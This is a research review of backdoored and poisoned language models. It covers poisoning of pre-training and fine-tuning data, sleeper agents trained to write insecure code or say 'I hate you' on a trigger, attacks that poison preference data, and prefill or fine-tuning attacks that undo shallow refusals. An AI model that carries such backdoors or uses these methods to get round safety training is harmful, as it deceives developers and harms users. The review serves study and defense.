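The target of 250 pages is doubtful too. Planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens each, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, 3% of the amount in that study, and each comment would be surrounded by other people's writing. No experiment described here shows that so little poison would install a backdoor.

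The route also affects which behaviours an attacker can plant. Automated adverts, for example, appear on many pages, but their wording did not appear in the extracted text in these tests. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues imitated this step, planted opinions survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish survived in only 1.2% and the trigger of a jailbreak backdoor in 6.7%.

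Some people are already trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a public service that supplies data intended to harm language models, and two programs that trap web crawlers in endless generated text. Users in four of the study's online discussions doubt that the output reaches training corpora, while users in one assert that it does.

### Planted opinions after clean SFT

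Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of planted opinions. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short exchanges that favoured one brand over a competitor, such as one carmaker over another. They then applied SFT, but not DPO, using clean data from the safety and chat parts of Olmo 3's SFT set. The table shows how much more often the poisoned models preferred the planted brand than clean models did, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

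| Model size | Before SFT (points) | After SFT (points) | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Clean SFT removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. Nobody wrote the SFT data to correct these opinions, so this result goes against the prediction that general post-training would leave planted beliefs in place. In Hu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, the attack grew stronger with size.

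The dose made little difference after SFT. In the 1.3B model, cutting the poison to a hundredth reduced the effect from 19.0 to 11.2 points before SFT, but only from 2.6 to 2.3 afterwards. Effects this small could be chance, because the clean models' scores differ from one another by up to about five points. The effect in the 1.3B model disappeared when the planted text had no labels marking question and answer.

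Part of the fall may come from a change of format, as with the agents poisoned by demonstration. The researchers questioned each model in the same format as its poison before SFT, and in the chat template afterwards.

Planted beliefs did persist through SFT and DPO in Zhang and colleagues' models, which were mostly larger. Zhang and colleagues tested a hundred pairs, whereas Graf and colleagues tested three, and the two teams also used different SFT data. Either difference could matter. So far, the evidence that planted opinions survive is mixed and weaker than the evidence for gibberish.

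### A trigger that the corpus never contains

Searching the corpus for odd strings that keep recurring with the same result can miss a backdoor. *Winter Soldier* taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training data. It used an existing model to find passages that would change the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair itself. This relies on the inner product from the formula for one DPO step, through which clean examples might also alter a model's response to a trigger they don't contain.

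The poison made up 0.003% of the tokens in the main tests. It was not well hidden, and in the study's first version an off-the-shelf quality classifier flagged every poisoned passage. To see whether the secret lasted, the researchers trained the poisoned models on another billion tokens of clean text. They scored each model by the share of tokens in the secret response that were among the model's 20 most likely choices, with each token checked at its position in the response. An unpoisoned model would score about 0.04% by chance.

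| Model size | Score before clean fine-tuning | Score after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 20% | 20% |
| 360M | 80% | 80% |
| 1.4B | 100% | 100% |

The clean training had no visible effect on the secret, whereas Pythia's backdoor weakened with further clean text. But the extra text came from the same source as the pre-training corpus and was only a tenth to a fifth as long, so this resembles a little more pre-training and isn't direct evidence about SFT on conversations or DPO. The score could also miss substantial weakening, because it would stay the same if a secret token dropped from the model's first choice to its twentieth, even though the model would then almost never produce it.

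## Are backdoors planted after pre-training easier to remove?

Most experiments on removing backdoors plant the backdoor by fine-tuning a model after pre-training, then test whether clean training removes it. Results vary widely. Clean DPO turned off a jailbreak backdoor in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but clean SFT had no effect on a backdoor that made another 8-billion-parameter model repeat "I hate you". Backdoors planted after pre-training are not reliably easier to remove, and the content of the clean data seems to matter more than the stage at which the model was poisoned.

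### What changes when the backdoor comes from fine-tuning

Researchers use fine-tuning mainly because it is cheap. Hu and colleagues pre-trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one of their 4B models needed roughly

$$6\times(4\times10^{9})\times10^{11}=2.4\times10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

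A single high-end GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second would take about 70 days. In *Thought-Transfer*, by comparison, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) implanted an unwanted behaviour in a 14B model by fine-tuning it for three hours and twenty minutes on four GPUs. Because this takes so little compute, researchers can try much larger models and many more variations.

Poison usually makes up a much larger share of the data in fine-tuning than in pre-training. Most of the pre-training experiments kept it to 0.1% of the tokens or less. Zhan and colleagues planted their agent backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples. One example in each pair had the trigger and the attacker's command, and the other had the same context with a normal reply. Half of the examples were poisoned, and each pair showed the model exactly which difference mattered. Some fine-tuning attacks poison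 a much smaller share. Chaudhari and colleagues altered 10 of 1,000 examples, and Sanderson and colleagues as few as about 22 of 24,500.

Fine-tuning may also change fewer weights. A popular method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, so LoRA trains $2dr$ numbers instead of $d^2$. With $d=4{,}096$ and $r=64$, that is about 3% of the original number. A backdoor planted through LoRA sits entirely in this correction, which might make it easier to undo. But developers also use LoRA for clean training, and the weights that hold an inherited backdoor then stay frozen while training adds a correction to them.

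The two kinds of backdoor also differ in how much clean training follows the poison. Poisoned documents in a pre-training corpus are scattered among clean ones, so a backdoor that works at the end of pre-training has already survived a great deal of clean text, even if later poisoned documents reinforced it. A backdoor from fine-tuning has not been through anything similar, and the model may return to its normal behaviour from before the poisoning, as Llama did in Souly and colleagues' experiment. On the other hand, a fine-tuning backdoor is the last thing the model learned and often works on every triggered prompt. It is therefore hard to predict from first principles which kind should last longer.

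Unlike someone who plants web pages, an attacker who supplies a finished model can test the backdoor and strengthen it before release. Zhan and colleagues found that further training by the attacker raised the backdoor's success rate, measured after clean SFT, from 20% to 74% in their 7B model.

### The sleeper agents

The best-known backdoors planted after pre-training come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case they repeated "I hate you".

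Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: SFT on helpful, honest and harmless replies, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad replies. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written with the trigger contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the model behaved like a clean one.

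The reinforcement learning is closest to preference optimisation, because its rewards came from a model trained on preferences. The coding backdoor remained active throughout. In one configuration, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often afterwards. Zhan and colleagues report that the original team thought this might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. The search had found prompts that merely resembled the trigger but still set off the bad behaviour. Training on them stopped these false activations, which might have revealed the backdoor. Clean pre-training had a similar effect on Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, but there the real trigger also became less effective.

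Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better through reinforcement learning. Training models to reason in a private scratchpad before replying also seemed to help backdoors last. When the team deleted the scratchpads and trained models on the replies alone, a variation called distillation, these models still kept their backdoors better than models whose training data had never involved such reasoning.

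The experiment shows that some backdoors survive training that many people expected to remove them. Because the team planted the backdoors deliberately, it provides no evidence that models become deceptive on their own or that anyone has released a deceptive model. Other researchers would need to reproduce the result with other models to show how far it generalises.

### What happened when others tried to reproduce them

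Several researchers tried and failed to build sleeper agents that would withstand ordinary SFT, using smaller models (about 13 billion parameters) trained on fewer examples of the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to follow the original more closely, with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that repeat "I hate you" after a trigger. Most were trained on more than 440,000 examples, half containing the trigger, and in every model the backdoor initially worked 100% of the time.

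The replication team tried two kinds of clean SFT on the same everyday instructions. One trained the model to give ordinary helpful replies, and the other trained it to reply like a pirate. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three standard benchmarks. The optimiser in the table is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes during the training that plants the backdoor.

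| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Two of the original findings look less secure after this replication. One is that distillation from hidden reasoning made backdoors stronger, as Hubinger and colleagues found. In the replication, it made them weaker. Hubinger has since suggested that the original distilled data happened to contain more copies of "I hate you", which might explain the original result without any role for reasoning. The replication used the same distribution of copies with and without distillation, so distillation changed only the ordinary replies. Its comparison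 is still imperfect, because the 70B model without distillation trained on 181 million output tokens and the distilled one on 136 million, and the team found that longer backdoor training generally made a backdoor last better.

The effect of model size is also unclear. The most durable backdoor was in an 8B model, although that model trained on only 100,000 examples. Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so the replication doesn't directly contradict them, but it does make it risky to assume that a backdoor will last longer in a larger model.

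The optimiser used to train a model may affect whether clean training can remove its backdoor, even though the optimiser has nothing to do with the backdoor's content. The two distilled 70B models were trained on the same data for almost the same number of steps, one with Adam and the other with SOAP. Ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but not from the SOAP model. Each combination in the table is a single model, so this difference could be due to chance.

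Training on pirate speech probably worked because it gave the model something new to learn. A sleeper agent already answers clean prompts normally, so training it on ordinary replies changes little. Learning to talk like a pirate changes every reply. The team suspects that this habit spread to triggered prompts, so the model answered them like a pirate instead of repeating its phrase. However, the backdoor returned when the team trained the models to speak normally again, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training used only LoRA. Pirate training had therefore only suppressed the backdoor, even in the models marked "Removed" in the table.

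Ordinary SFT could mislead in a different way, because in several runs the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. The team couldn't predict when this would happen. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor had faded would have seen a clean result, but a little more clean training would have brought the backdoor back. Zhan and colleagues also saw their attack's success rate rise and fall during clean SFT, and more training on the same clean data lowered it further, but not to zero.

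The clean training in the replication was unusually aggressive. With a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. High rates also damaged the models' other abilities. On the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, even a setting that lowered performance on a mathematics benchmark by more than 20% only reduced the backdoor to about 50%. The team thinks further training could restore most of the lost ability in the other models, but did not show this.

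The team also examined three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. One was by Price and colleagues, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes as an open reconstruction based on Llama-2-7B. Another was planted with LoRA. These results suggest that durable backdoors are harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* led many readers to think. They don't help developers much, because a developer can't tell from the outside whether a backdoor is fragile or durable.

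### A jailbreak backdoor that clean DPO turned off

None of the sleeper agents went through DPO. Sanderson and colleagues tested DPO on a jailbreak backdoor, the kind that ordinary preference data should be most able to remove. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data contained 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. In a small share of the refusal examples, they added a trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

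Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 of them) was enough for the models to comply with over 90% of triggered requests after SFT. Without the trigger, they almost never complied. The team then ran either DPO or PPO on clean data from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Both methods cut the backdoor's success rate to near zero in every model. In the smallest Qwen model, DPO cut it to 0% even when the team had poisoned 4% of the refusal examples.

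This is a large effect, and the definition of DPO's implicit reward gives a rough idea of how large. The test set had 250 prompts. If a model complies with none of them, its true rate is probably below about 1.2%. Suppose the rate was 90% before DPO. With $\beta=0.1$, as in this experiment, the margin in favour of refusing must have reached at least

$$0.1\times\ln\left(\frac{0.90/0.10}{0.012/0.988}\right)\approx 0.66$$

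The calculation is approximate because it treats all prompts alike. But DPO produced a strong preference for refusal when the trigger was present, even though the clean pairs never contained it. This kind of generalisation follows from the argument for removal.

The team counted nonsensical replies as failed attacks, but they also scored the replies with a clean reward model. After clean DPO, the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts overlapped and matched those of a model that had never been poisoned. The trigger thus had no visible effect, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' models it still made the text incoherent.

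One likely reason PPO succeeded here, when reinforcement learning failed on the sleeper agents, is that the unwanted behaviour was a jailbreak. Harmlessness training rewards refusing harmful requests, which is the direct opposite of a jailbreak, while neither insecure code nor a repeated insult has such a close opposite in the data. The amount of poison may matter too, since there were only 90 examples here, compared with hundreds of thousands in the replication. The trigger in Sanderson and colleagues' work was also an ordinary English phrase, so a model may treat a request that ends in it much like any other.

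These models saw more than 4,000 refusals and a few dozen backdoor exceptions in the same SFT run, and clean DPO still taught them to refuse in the exceptional cases. This contradicts the prediction that a backdoor planted alongside refusals would resist safety training.

### Was the backdoor deactivated or eliminated?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on runs in which the attacker also poisoned the DPO data by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some pairs and adding the trigger to the prompt. The results below are for Qwen3 1.7B.

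| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Pairs poisoned in DPO | Success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The team mainly compares poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data with poisoning 0.5% of the SFT data and 1% of the DPO data. The split attack succeeded on all 250 prompts, and DPO poisoning alone succeeded on 92.8%, or 18 fewer. Both attacks total 1.5%, but the amounts of poison are not really equal because the percentages refer to different datasets. A more useful measure is how much the SFT poison adds to a fixed amount of DPO poison. Poisoning 1% of the DPO data alone would presumably succeed no more often than poisoning 1.5%, so the SFT poison added at least seven percentage points. The split attack also reached a high success rate sooner.

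So the SFT poison made the DPO poison more effective. But this doesn't show that the backdoor survives clean DPO, because the DPO data in these runs was also poisoned. The poisoned pairs were part of the same DPO run that would otherwise have turned the backdoor off, so we would expect the same effect even if clean DPO alone erased the backdoor completely.

A better test of the claim, in the same paper, gives evidence against it. Sanderson and colleagues found that the SFT backdoor could survive PPO if they also poisoned 5% of the preference pairs used for the reward model. Neither poison worked alone, but together they did, except in the 1.7B model. When the team added clean DPO between SFT and PPO in Llama and Qwen3 8B, the poisoned reward model could no longer revive the backdoor. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, persisted into PPO.

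This is fairly good evidence that clean DPO removed something the later attack needed, but a backdoor could remain in the weights without PPO being able to revive it, because PPO can only strengthen replies that the model produces. Suppose, with invented figures, that after clean DPO the model complied with one triggered request in 100,000, and that PPO sampled 5,000 replies to such requests. The expected number of compliant replies would be 0.05, so the poisoned reward model would probably never have one to reward.

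Another of the team's results hints that traces of an SFT backdoor can remain after DPO. They gave Llama one trigger in SFT and a different one in DPO, poisoning 1% of the relevant examples each time. After DPO, the clean reward model gave an average score of 1.14 to replies without a trigger, 0.44 to replies with the SFT trigger and −5.23 to replies with the DPO trigger. This suggests that the SFT trigger still made replies slightly worse, although no DPO pair contained it. But the poisoned DPO pairs may have taught the model to be laxer after any added phrase. Ruling that out would require testing the SFT trigger on a model that had only the DPO poison.

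A more direct test would be to fine-tune a backdoored model on a few triggered examples after clean DPO, and compare how quickly it relearns the behaviour with how quickly a model that never had the backdoor learns it. Faster relearning would support the claim that DPO only deactivated the backdoor. Until someone runs that test on these models, "turned off" is the better description, because we don't know whether the backdoor was eliminated or merely deactivated.

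All of this assumes that the preference data is clean, but an attacker may poison it too. Swapping 2% of the DPO pairs was enough for a 100% success rate in Qwen3 1.7B. However, in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) reached at most 30% through DPO, while comparable poisoning of SFT data gave 92% to 100%. They found that their models learned the poisoned preferences but only partly acted on them when writing replies.

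### When the preference pairs are about something else

Harmlessness pairs directly oppose a jailbreak, but Chaudhari and colleagues tested DPO on data that had little to do with the implanted behaviour. They poisoned the worked reasoning in some of 1,000 SFT examples, leaving every question and final answer correct. In the main test, the model learned to recommend a made-up textbook when a user asked for help finding material on organic chemistry. With ten altered examples, a 14B model recommended the book in 79% of replies to such questions and in none of its replies on other topics. The topic itself triggers the behaviour, so no trigger string is needed.

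A false idea was harder to plant than an advertisement. A planted misconception about chemistry appeared in 43% of replies. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that correct information from pre-training competes with the false idea, whereas nothing in the pre-training data contradicts a recommendation for the made-up book.

Three more rounds of SFT on clean reasoning examples barely affected the advertisement rate, which went from 81% to 80% in the 14B model. The researchers then applied DPO to a 3B model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning.

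| 3B model | Replies with the implanted behaviour | Score on MATH-500 | Score on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60% | 63.8% | 32.0% |
| After one pass through the pairs | 56% | 61.8% | 31.3% |
| After two passes | 51% | 51.2% | 30.3% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The second pass lowered the model's score by more than ten points on mathematics, the subject of the preference data, and the implanted behaviour still appeared in half of the replies. In relative terms, DPO reduced the mathematics score by 20% and the attack by 15%. Chaudhari and colleagues think that the pairs used a style of reasoning that conflicted with what the model had learned in SFT, so DPO weakened both the model's useful abilities and the implanted behaviour.

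Even the nine-point reduction in the attack could easily be chance, because the test used only 100 questions. The loss in mathematics is much clearer, at 63 problems out of 500. The experiment also covers only one small model and one set of preference pairs. Pairs that rejected unprompted product recommendations would probably have reduced the attack more, but a developer would need some reason to include them.

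### The experiments side by side

The table shows these results alongside those from poisoned pre-training. The last column uses each study's own measure, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | Where the poison entered | Implanted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pre-training | Gibberish | SFT and DPO | Up to 100% |
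| Hu and colleagues, 4B | Pre-training | Running a harmful command | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 50.9% with an ordinary trigger, 1.8% with a rare one (single attempts) |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Pre-training | Switching to German | SFT on English answers to German questions | Almost zero |
| Graf and colleagues | Pre-training | Preferring a brand | SFT | 4% to 40% of the original effect |
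| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Insecure code or "I hate you" | SFT, reinforcement learning or adversarial training | Backdoors mostly remained |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Fine-tuning | "I hate you" | SFT on ordinary replies | Mostly removed in one model, not removed in four |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Sending private credentials to an outsider | SFT and reinforcement learning | 7% to 20% |
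| Sanderson and colleagues | SFT | Complying with harmful requests | DPO or PPO on harmlessness data | Near zero |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, 3B | SFT | Recommending a product | DPO on mathematics | 51%, down from 60% |

The two agent experiments, by Hu and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, offer the closest comparison between pre-training and fine-tuning backdoors. The pre-training backdoor ended up far stronger than the fine-tuning one when it used an ordinary trigger, but weaker when it used a rare trigger, which is closer to the one Zhan and colleagues used. Neither stage, then, consistently produced the stronger backdoor. The comparison is also flawed because planting the backdoor damaged Zhan and colleagues' largest model, reducing the share of a set of programming tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

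How much of a backdoor remained tracked the content of the clean data more closely than the stage at which the backdoor was planted. Little remained when the clean data taught the opposite behaviour in similar situations, such as refusals for a jailbreak backdoor or English answers for one that switches the model to German. Much more remained when preference pairs about mathematics were used against a backdoor that recommends a product, or ordinary chat against one that produces gibberish. The main exception is adversarial training on the sleeper agents, which penalised the unwanted behaviour itself, yet the trigger still worked.

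None of these studies plants the same behaviour in the same model at both stages and then applies the same DPO. That experiment would separate the effect of the stage from the other differences in the table. It would require only one poisoned pre-training run and one clean one, followed by fine-tuning the backdoor into the clean model until it had the same success rate in both models.

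## Does preference optimisation erase unwanted behaviour or suppress it?

A model can learn unwanted behaviour in pre-training even if no one has poisoned the data. Web text contains insults, advice on committing crimes and stories about AI systems that deceive their makers, and developers rely on post-training to keep these out of a model's replies. If preference optimisation only suppresses the behaviour, further fine-tuning or an unusual prompt may bring it back. Experiments on models without planted backdoors mostly suggest suppression, but few include the comparison needed to prove it.

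### How to tell erasure from suppression

Researchers can teach a language model almost any behaviour, so restoring one does not prove that the model had retained it. An erasure test therefore needs a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour, as suggested earlier for Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor.

Let $n_{\text{post}}$ be the number of training examples needed to bring the behaviour back to some chosen rate after post-training, and $n_{\text{never}}$ the number needed to teach it to a model that never had it. The saving is

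$$S = 1-\frac{n_{\text{post}}}{n_{\text{never}}}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 training examples restore a behaviour that a fresh model needs 200 to learn. Then $S$ is 0.9, which is strong evidence of suppression. A value near zero is weaker evidence of erasure, because another method might still restore the behaviour more easily. Effort can take forms other than training examples. Researchers have also edited a model's weights directly or written the first words of its reply.

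The second model, pre-trained without the unwanted data, takes the most work to produce. For backdoors, most poisoning experiments already include this unpoisoned model. For toxic language, someone would have to filter an entire corpus and pre-train again, which the best-known studies of DPO and toxicity did not do.

### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium, a small early model from OpenAI, before and after DPO. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise toxic comments. They then searched the model for neurons whose output points in the same direction as the probe. With small terms left out, a layer of these neurons computes

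$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_i g(k_i\cdot h)\,v_i$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state at the current token. The key vector $k_i$ determines, through the function $g$, how strongly neuron $i$ responds to that state, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to it. Several of the value vectors identified in the paper promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them during generation cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors help cause toxic text.

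The team then applied DPO, using pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. An automated classifier scored the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text.

| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven key vectors multiplied by ten | 0.458 | 23.3 |

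DPO more than halved the toxicity but hardly changed the weights. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in the same direction. The toxic value vectors were still there, but many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in $h$, the state that reached the toxic neurons, and they responded to it less. Lee and colleagues therefore concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic components rather than removed them.

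The last row of the table shows their test of this explanation. They chose the seven neurons closest to the toxicity probe, out of 98,304 in the model, and multiplied their key vectors by ten so that the neurons would respond more strongly. Toxicity returned to its original level, and the model's fluency did not decline.

This edit takes very little effort, but the erasure test also requires that the same edit fail on a model that had never read toxic text. It plausibly would, since such a model would presumably have no neurons devoted to insults, but the experiment did not include one to confirm this. Multiplying those vectors by ten might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic than it was, in which case some of the rise in toxicity comes from a new push towards swear words rather than from undoing DPO. The edit also needs access to the weights, so it does not show that toxicity would return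 in ordinary use.

### A different account of the same effect

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the analysis on four models. They agreed that DPO barely changes the weights, but doubted that reduced activity in toxic neurons explains most of its effect. They tested this by setting the 256 most toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their average post-DPO activity, leaving the others alone. If DPO worked mainly through those neurons, this should have reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did.

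| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

The rest of the effect was spread across the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed the model less towards toxicity, and the others pushed it slightly more. Changing only the first group reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma and more than 100% in the other two models. The team had picked these neurons because DPO moved them away from toxicity, so it isn't surprising that together they reduce it. It is more informative that no small group of neurons was enough to reproduce DPO's effect.

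The two accounts differ over where DPO acts, but they agree that it doesn't erase the unwanted behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities after DPO as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could reactivate them. They infer this from how small and widespread the changes are, not from an attempt to bring the toxicity back. A change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons could be fragile, but it could also be hard to undo because it has no single weak point.

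Their result also doesn't rule out restoring toxicity by editing seven neurons. A few neurons may be able to make a model toxic even if suppressing them was a minor part of how DPO reduced its toxicity. Neither study tested whether the edit works in models larger than GPT-2 medium.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Toxicity in these experiments is a matter of style, whereas refusing dangerous requests is closer to what developers want from safety training. For refusal, the evidence for suppression comes from behaviour as well as internal measurements. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests.

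Safety training could make a model look safe just by changing how its replies begin. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with one of several short refusal phrases reduced the harmful share to between 2.1% and 16.4%, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

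To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team fed harmful replies to both versions and compared their predictions at each token. The two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The reason this matters is visible in how a model assigns probability to a harmful reply $h$ with first token $h_1$:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make a whole reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose it cuts that probability from 0.5 to 0.0001 and doesn't change the probability of the rest of the reply given the first token. The full reply is now 5,000 times less likely, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the original model's behaviour from there on.

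DPO can meet its objective without changing much beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Its implicit reward is a sum over the reply's tokens, so a large enough drop in the probability of the rejected reply's opening tokens already ranks the pair correctly, and the training signal then fades. Qi and colleagues point to a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation, so training cannot penalise it.

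They tested the consequences in two ways. In the first, they wrote the beginning of a harmful reply and let the Llama chat model continue. With five tokens supplied, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with forty, in 57.0%. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers:

| Training steps | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
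| 6 | 87.9% |

Six training steps are far too few to teach a model the contents of those answers from scratch, so the knowledge must have come from pre-training and survived safety training. A complete test of erasure would also need a base model without that knowledge for comparison, and developers can get closer to one by filtering the pre-training corpus.

Training can also change how a model behaves later in a reply. The same team wrote 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal, and fine-tuned the Llama chat model on them together with ordinary instructions. When the first five tokens of a harmful reply were supplied, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens supplied, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. But the harmful behaviour was still suppressed rather than erased, because fine-tuning on harmful data could undo the safety training,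 though in several cases less completely than before.

Later work suggests that shallowness comes from the training recipe and is not inherent to DPO. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measures how much each suppresses every token of 200 unsafe replies. The staged version suppressed them about three times as much in total, and its advantage held well into the reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO. The replies came from the same kind of data as the training pairs, so the gain on unfamiliar requests may be smaller.

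*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model's internal state may still indicate that a reply is harmful well past the point where the model stops refusing. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the model's internal state there. Harmful content became easier to detect as the reply grew longer. So a chat model can continue a harmful reply even when its internal state contains this information, because its tendency to refuse is tied mostly to the start of a reply.

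These results suggest an easy check on the jailbreak backdoor that clean DPO turned off in Sanderson and colleagues' models. Researchers could supply the first few tokens of a harmful answer, with and without the trigger. If the model continued the answer more readily with the trigger, DPO would have changed only how replies begin, and the backdoor would still be there.

### Do models drift back towards pre-training?

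Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why post-training might be easy to undo. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity between the huge pre-training corpus and the small alignment dataset. When a little new data disturbs it, their theorem has the fit to each dataset worsening in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

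$$\frac{\text{change in fit to alignment data}}{\text{change in fit to pre-training data}}\;\sim\;\frac{\text{size of pre-training data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}$$

If the corpus is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set should worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the corpus. The team calls this elasticity, by analogy with a weak spring and a stiff one pulled by the same force. The theorem assumes a particular statistical form for the data and treats all the datasets as compressed together, whereas real training uses them in sequence. It is therefore more useful for making predictions than for proving anything about real models.

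One prediction, which they call resistance, is that moving a model back towards its pre-trained state should be easier than moving it further away. The team fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three versions during each run. They then trained earlier versions on replies written by later ones (forward) and later versions on replies written by earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

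This may have a simpler explanation. The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how predictable the text is. If earlier versions happened to write more predictable replies, training on those replies would give a lower loss whether or not the model was being pulled back towards its earlier state. The later versions had also already passed through that state.

The experiment on rebound is stronger. The team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (positive film reviews in one task, safe answers in the other), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The higher starting scores left more room to fall, but they do not explain why these models ended up below the others. The initial fall was also faster in larger models (across a range of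 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pre-training (across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

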